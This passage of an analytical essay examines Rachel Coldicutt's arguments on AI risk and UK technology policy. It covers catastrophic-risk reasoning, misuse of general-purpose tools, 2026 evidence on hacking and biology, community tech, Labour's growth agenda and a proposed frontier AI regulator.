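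The philosopher Huw Price (2024) gave the main reason for doubt in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers' warnings about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

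Price suggested a crude upper limit of one in ten million for the risk, because eight billion lives are at stake. That is roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million deaths on average, and no benefits model does that much damage.

This reasoning has a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster makes even a tiny probability decisive, anyone can win the argument by inventing a bigger disaster. Price replied, correctly, that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but they are still guesses about scenarios with many unstated assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed these scenarios, which centre on a power-seeking intelligence that seizes control of infrastructure or humanity.

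Coldicutt could accept Price's rule and still put present harms first, because how much to spend on a risk also depends on what the money would change. Officials can retrain a model that flags too many older claimants and check the results a year later, but nobody can say how much another £1 million would lower the chance of extinction.

The rule weakens her argument more where she treats people's motives as a reason to doubt them. Price criticised the journal Nature for comparing warnings of catastrophe to a magician's sleight of hand, and Coldicutt's phrase "narrative trick" uses almost the same image. He thought decision-makers should disregard attacks on motive unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. By that test, her suspicion is fair when an executive has a product to sell, but much less so in Hinton's case.

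Price also argued that governments don't have to choose, because responsible regulation must deal with both kinds of risk and decisions made now limit later choices. A law requiring companies to test models before release, report serious accidents and pay for damage would apply both to an image generator that undresses people and to a chatbot that helps with a pathogen. The overlap is only partial, because an expert on pathogens can't audit a benefits model and governments still have to divide the budget. Even so, Coldicutt's case for acting on present harms now is much stronger than her case for making work on extreme risks wait.

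### General-purpose tools as weapons

Coldicutt made a separate argument in the January piece, where she answered the question in her title with "At the moment, no." Companies make general-purpose AI for people to adapt, so an army or an abuser can adapt it too. She expected more conflict, citing a UK government review that foresaw heightened risk lasting beyond the 2030s, and she doubted that legislators and international bodies could agree on binding rules before the harm had spread. She therefore argued that developers had to build in limits on use from the start. She also wanted it to become socially unacceptable, not just illegal, to create harmful technologies without regard for their use.

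Most of her wartime examples are not AI. She mentioned Google Maps, which had to suspend its service in Ukraine because it was showing which places were busy, and video sites, where one person might learn to fix a washing machine and another to take a tank. These examples support her view that ordinary tools can become dangerous in a war without a large advance in capability. They also show that "no harm" is a demanding standard, since a lorry or a telephone would fail it. She accepted that nobody can anticipate every use of a flexible tool, so it is hard to see how developers could build in every limit from the start.

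Some uses are easy to foresee, though. In the week of her talk, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on Twitter, and Coldicutt blamed Microsoft's AI tools. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talked about guardrails on NBC News. Coldicutt replied that decent precautions should have been in place "long before". She was right, because people had been making fake sexual images of women for years, and a team that held even one consequence-scanning session on an image generator should have foreseen this use.

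The case gives weaker support to some of her other claims. She described ChatGPT and Bard as "designed to be unmoderatable", but the case involved a different product, and both chatbots' developers did filter requests, though imperfectly. The images also had nothing to do with war. Swift was not a powerless victim either, which probably helps explain why a chief executive was answering questions about her within days.

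Coldicutt is closer to AI safety researchers on misuse than her tone suggests. Axios explained that "doom" covers bad actors weaponising powerful AI as well as systems slipping beyond human control, so the term she mocks includes part of what she fears. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that the risks from people misusing AI were more urgent than the risk of AI taking over, but that he had chosen to warn about the latter because people didn't seem to understand it very well.

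Unlike these researchers, Coldicutt largely left loss of control aside. They usually ask how much a new model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and a textbook, while she worried about tools already on the market, and about governments and armies as much as lone criminals. She also trusted technical checks less, writing that removing the bias from an algorithm would not redeem a product that "quite simply should not exist". She wanted workers and communities to press boards to refuse such products.

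### Hacking and biology in 2026

By 2026 there was much better evidence about how easily people could turn general-purpose models into weapons. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

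The case of Mythos Preview supports Coldicutt's claim that people can easily use adaptable tools for attacks, since it was not a specialised hacking program. It also supports the approach she criticised, because the danger grew with the model's capability. "Dangerous capabilities", the phrase she had doubted in 2023, describes this danger well. A government that had monitored only the tools that existed in January 2024 would have missed it.

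The evidence from biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against one of the main reasons for the summit's focus, the fear that a chatbot could easily enable an amateur to make biological weapons. It doesn't rule out the danger, because a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, the models were from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might gain more than a novice. The contrast with hacking makes sense because a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, whereas a hacker can run code as soon as a model has written it.

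Coldicutt's remedy looks more workable than it did in 2024. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards limited the use of a general-purpose tool from launch, much as she had asked. But Anthropic chose the limits itself, as it had chosen who could use Mythos Preview, and Coldicutt had warned against relying on "a sense of corporate responsibility". Another company could release a similar model without safeguards, and if it published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, users could remove any limits it had added.

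## Community technology and her criticism of UK AI policy since 2024

Coldicutt proposes getting more out of existing technology and giving local groups more control over it, rather than building policy around the frontier. She set out this approach in *Tech for Today – and for Tomorrow* (2024), which she drafted with her colleague Tom McGrath. The paper began as a provocation for Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour leadership, so she presumably hoped the next government would adopt its ideas. Labour won the election that July, and within months she was criticising its technology policy too.

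### Community tech

Community tech is hardware or software that benefits a community group and that the group influences or controls. Influence is a low bar, since a group that only persuades a supplier to change an app would meet it. Coldicutt says community tech meets needs that the market can't or won't meet, or shouldn't meet by default. Her social enterprise had been supporting a network of hundreds of such groups since 2021, with the funder Power to Change. In a podcast interview, Byford and Coldicutt's *Careful technology with Rachel Coldicutt* (2025), she said they include social care co-ops, skate parks and arts centres.

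Her plan started with affordable internet access, because 7% of households had none at home and others were going into debt to pay for it. She wanted the government to reclassify the internet as an essential utility. People would learn technical skills in community workshops as well as in colleges, and community organisations would get steadier funding so they could spend less time applying for grants. They would share data and code to avoid building the same thing twice. The government would set one national vision, with separate delivery plans for regions, towns and neighbourhoods.

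The paper's most detailed example is Knowle West Media Centre, an arts and technology collective on a council-built estate in Bristol, in an area among the most deprived 5% in England. The centre trained 30 local people to use digital design and manufacturing tools, and worked with residents to design and deliver two low-carbon homes. It also started a community enterprise, We Can Make, to continue the work. The aim was to keep the jobs and skills on the estate.

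Two homes and 30 trainees are a small result compared with a national policy. The paper doesn't report the cost or whether the trainees found work. Coldicutt would probably reject a test based on size, since she thinks building for scale means "picking winners and losers" and expects many small groups to learn from one another. In that case, the test is whether later neighbourhoods can do the work more cheaply than the first.

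Software has the best chance of spreading from one community to another. Carbon Co-op, an energy co-operative in Greater Manchester, offers a system that lets households control the devices that use the most electricity from a dashboard, and another co-op could in principle run the same code. The trust that Carbon Co-op's members have in it would be harder to copy. Of the paper's proposals, affordable internet access would most easily reach everyone, but it needs national regulation and isn't really community tech.

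### Communities as an early warning system

Coldicutt's larger claim is that communities can govern AI, which neither example shows. She made it in *Putting the lid on Pandora's Box*, a December 2023 essay on how communities could detect harm from AI, resist it and seek redress. She explained how they could detect harm most fully in *People Not Code*, an essay for the British Academy that proposes a Digital Civil Society Observatory.

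She argued there that UK governments wait until a harm is widespread before acting. The Online Safety Act became law in 2023, more than two decades after search engines became commonplace. Advice charities, parents' groups and unions often notice trouble earlier, through what forecasters call weak signals. With the Universal Credit model, for example, an adviser might have met several foreign claimants whose advances were late, long before anyone outside the department saw any statistics. The Observatory would pay such groups to record what they noticed, compare their reports and publish assessments of a technology's social impact. It would be a public body alongside the AI Safety Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Treasury and the National Lottery Community Fund would each pay half.

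Coldicutt thought polls and citizens' juries could not do this job because the organisers choose the questions. She also noted that the public broadly supports AI in policing despite growing evidence that it can make policing less accurate. The public may well be wrong about that, but the example weakens her argument, because a body that speaks for campaigners and unelected charities could be further from public opinion than a poll is.

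Detection is also the easiest of the three tasks. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* lists three things the public needs to challenge AI companies: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information. The Observatory would supply the information and some money for organising. But its planned work consists of research, policy proposals and training. It could not switch off a harmful system or order compensation, so people would still need a court or a regulator for redress.

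Communities have less influence when a company builds the model abroad. Tenants in Leeds can object to their council's chatbot, press the council to cancel the contract and take the council to court in England. But they can't inspect a model that runs on servers in California, and they may not know when its developer has changed it. Communities can therefore affect how a public body uses AI, but have little effect on how a company develops it. Many groups don't control their own tools either. In *Words Matter*, a newsletter from December 2024, Coldicutt described WhatsApp, which a lot of community organising depends on, as "default privately owned public infrastructure".

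### Labour's case for growth

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In office, ministers talked more about growth. On 13 January 2025 they published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to mainline AI "into the veins" of the nation, a phrase Computer Weekly later quoted back at his successor.

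Ministers argued that AI could make businesses and public services more productive, and that Britain would gain more if the data centres and companies were based there. In *Peter Kyle's speech at Giant Ideas*, the technology secretary argued for AI Growth Zones, areas that would attract private investment in infrastructure. Many would be in places with spare land and electricity. He promised start-ups and training campuses there, not "an anonymous black box by the side of the motorway", and said that over 200 places had come forward.

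The Growth Zone policy overlaps with Coldicutt's own plan more than her criticism suggests. She too wanted investment outside the usual places, and *Tech for Today* counts it as a problem that half of British businesses had no plans to use AI. It also describes three west London boroughs pausing housebuilding in 2022 because nearby data centres needed so much electricity, which is a decent argument for building new ones where there is spare power. The main disagreement is over who decides and who owns the result. A Growth Zone depends on a company choosing to come, whereas residents in Knowle West helped to design what they got.

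Kyle had also said that the government needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft, according to Shearer and Davies. In February 2025 he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Meanwhile the promised law did not appear. Open Rights Group, writing about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, called AI's most visible failures in the UK a predictable result of concentrated power and the decision not to regulate.

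### From stories of doom to stories of growth

Coldicutt's slogan in November 2023 was "Let's make AI work for 8 billion people not 8 billionaires". A year later she changed "AI" to "technology" and used the slogan as the title of a newsletter arguing for progressive technology policy in the UK. By then she was less worried about predictions of extinction than about a government rushing to copy Silicon Valley.

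*Words Matter*, her clearest attack on that habit, responds to a speech in which Pat McFadden, a senior cabinet minister, called for the state to think "a little bit more like a start-up" and praised Airbnb, WhatsApp and Spotify. Coldicutt argued that a start-up can choose its customers and gamble with investors' money, but a public service has to look after everyone. She compared delivering care with methods designed for scale to looking after a baby with a hammer. She also objected to Kyle's view that Britain should treat technology companies like nation states.

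Coldicutt's point about risk is a good one. A failed test in the benefits system can leave someone without money for food, while a failed test at Spotify means a listener hears the wrong song. But McFadden mainly proposed that small teams try things out and learn from the results, and she didn't object to that. She admitted that experienced people in digital government liked the speech and were probably right about delivery. Much of her essay is therefore about his vocabulary, and she doesn't show that a minister's use of the word "start-up" leads to worse services.

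The day after the Action Plan came out, Coldicutt told Byford that it was full of references to elite talent and the cutting edge. She said each leap ahead should come with a concerted effort to bring everybody along, and that ministers could support inclusive innovation around the country alongside the plan: "We can do both at once." Her next newsletter, *Let the Right One In*, considered what Musk's role in Washington meant for British policy.

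Her view of how the stories work stayed the same. In *Words Matter* she wrote that people use the same kind of language for hype and for panic, and that it directs money and attention towards a few heroic men. She went further in the interview, saying she thought the Tony Blair Institute, OpenAI, Musk and many of those who warn of existential risk were knowingly overstating the impact of AI. She offered no evidence that they knew, and this is a serious accusation against people who may believe what they say.

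Treating the two stories as one also hides the fact that people who expect a catastrophe usually want AI companies to slow down, while those who expect a boom want them to build faster. Labour's choices disappointed the first group, which lost the binding rules it wanted, as well as Coldicutt, who lost an institute that might have studied bias.

Her argument about the technology itself was weaker. She told Byford that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would not arrive. She expected narrow AI to achieve more and more, and called belief in general AI "almost like a religious belief". Since then, the biggest advances have come from general-purpose models, including the one Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability.

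### Whether AI was saving anyone money

*FOMO is not a strategy* (2024), named for the "fear of missing out", provides some workplace evidence for Coldicutt's case against the growth story. Her consultancy had worked extensively that year with non-technical organisations that were deciding what to do about AI. She found a small group of enthusiasts and very few attempts to automate a whole process. The gains went mostly to individuals, who saved a few minutes on boring or difficult tasks. For 2025 she predicted more people inventing their own ways of using AI, without "particularly notable organisational savings".

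This is weak evidence. Coldicutt did not say how many organisations there were, and clients of her firm, Careful Industries, are probably more cautious than most. She also sells advice on AI strategy. She acknowledged that the set was small and that her scepticism might lead her to look for flaws.

Her explanations are more useful than her sample. They describe obstacles that don't depend much on how good the model is. An organisation with messy records and unwritten rules can't save money just by switching on a system. A worker who gains ten minutes doesn't necessarily produce more by the end of the day, and few people will volunteer proof that a machine could do most of their job.

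She made an exception for fields such as software, logistics and accounting, where data is better organised and tasks repeat. The exception for software matters most now, because AI agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, far beyond the workplace shortcuts she described. An agent could also take over a lot of a charity's office work, but someone would still have to give it access to the records, write down the rules and take responsibility for its mistakes.

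Use has also spread well beyond the enthusiasts she described. By April 2026 she was describing a few corporate products as becoming the default for "everything that happens on a computer". This wider use doesn't refute her forecast, because millions of people can use a tool without their employers saving anything. Testing the forecast would require comparing organisations' costs and output before and after they adopted AI, not just counting how many businesses use it. She made the forecast for only one year, so it would be a mistake to plan around it in 2026.

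### The Society for Hopeful Technologists

By early 2025 Coldicutt thought that people who shared her views were too scattered to be heard. She told Byford that technology companies had spent at least €113 million lobbying in Brussels in 2021, while groups like hers competed for tiny budgets. In February she suggested that progressive technologists might need a union, and hundreds of people emailed her. *Help Design the Society for Hopeful Technologists* (2025) proposed a professional body instead. By then she had joined an existing union.

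The Society for Hopeful Technologists began with a survey, which 522 UK technologists answered in April and May. In its *Survey Results* (2025), 90% said the country needed an independent group to speak for socially progressive technologists, 75% said leading voices in technology did not represent them, and only 15% felt clearly able to raise concerns about the effects of technology. The respondents leaned towards public-interest work, and people who fill in a survey about designing such a society are likely to want one, so the results show demand among sympathisers rather than across the industry.

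Some accounts also overstate the survey's figures. The survey's summary puts the share who would pay a regular subscription at 50%, but the detailed results give 46%, with another 50% saying "maybe". Co-operatives UK's *Society for Hopeful Technologists*, a directory entry, puts the share of "UK tech workers" who feel unrepresented at 98%, compared with 75% in the survey. The same entry gives the Society, which volunteers set up, more than 800 members.

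More than 85% of respondents wanted the Society to argue for a progressive vision and engage with government policy, while 62% were interested in professional standards. An advocacy group can make a case to ministers, but it can do little for an engineer whose manager tells her to build something harmful. A union could at least represent her, so the move away from the original idea is a loss.

### Deskilling, forms and slowing down

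Coldicutt's 2026 newsletters are more pessimistic about the technology itself. In *"I've got an idea!" On pluralism and resisting deskilling* (2026), she argued that people who hand work to a language model are choosing not to build their own abilities. She accepted that this is sometimes fine, much as people sometimes take the train instead of walking, but she worried about people never walking. She made a similar argument about countries, which can either rely on American or Chinese models or invest in their own capabilities and new coalitions. She thought Britain was confusing "sovereignty" with producing highly valued start-ups.

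The same essay gives her fullest definition of AI safety, which comes from a review that Careful Industries was carrying out for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. It defines safe AI as AI that people create, deploy, use and maintain safely. A model whose makers exploited the workers who labelled its data would not count as safe, however well it behaved afterwards. This definition is almost the reverse of the institute's new remit. It brings neglected people into the discussion, but it also uses one word for very different problems. A company could pay its labellers properly, run on clean power and still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Officials would need a separate test for each problem, and would soon need separate names for them too.

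In *Forms don't love you back* (2026), she predicted that AI would make people fill in more forms, even if many of them looked like conversations. The database behind a chatbot still requires particular facts in a particular format, and it rarely leaves room for discretion. One could object that language models are unusually good at handling information that doesn't fit a box. In the council repairs example, a good model could pick out a passing mention of a baby in a damp room. Coldicutt would be right that this achieves nothing if the repairs system has no category for it and nobody has the authority to make an exception, but that fault lies in the service and would also exist with a paper form.

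She had argued in 2018 and 2020 that society needed better social infrastructure to keep up with digital change, but she now thought that "technology development" needed to slow down. Later that month, in *The Sports Car Theory of LLM Adoption*, she wondered whether decision makers would give up language models if the tools made them feel stupid.

### A frontier regulator, and Burnham's inheritance

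Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and inherited the Action Plan. His record gave Coldicutt's side some reason for hope. As mayor of Greater Manchester he had overseen the Green Summit, in which Carbon Co-op took part, and the Computer Weekly piece recalled his support for using technology to benefit the whole region. ARTICLE 19's *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026) urged him to make a "critical break" with the dominant American companies. Such a break would be expensive. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a very deep dependence on American technology and a deal, signed under Starmer, that was touted as bringing £150 billion of investment.

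The same dependence complicates a 2025 proposal for a UK regulator of the most advanced AI development. This proposal contrasts most sharply with Coldicutt's, which starts from the people affected by AI rather than its developers. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so one expert body could in principle examine them all, and it could act before a release instead of waiting for reports of harm. It would need legal powers to demand information and to delay or forbid a launch in Britain. Most of the companies are American, but many want British customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

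Such a regulator would have had no reason to look at the Universal Credit model, and it might adopt the companies' outlook because it would have to hire from them. Coldicutt's Observatory would be better in both respects, but it would learn about a dangerous model only after people had begun to use it, which is too late if the danger is a cyberattack. The two bodies would cover different risks, and her remark about doing both at once applies to them as much as to the Action Plan.

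Her change of mind makes the regulator more relevant to her own aims. Community groups can decline a product and the Society for Hopeful Technologists can campaign against one, but neither can make a large AI company develop its next model more slowly. A regulator with the power to hold back a release could at least delay the model's arrival in Britain.
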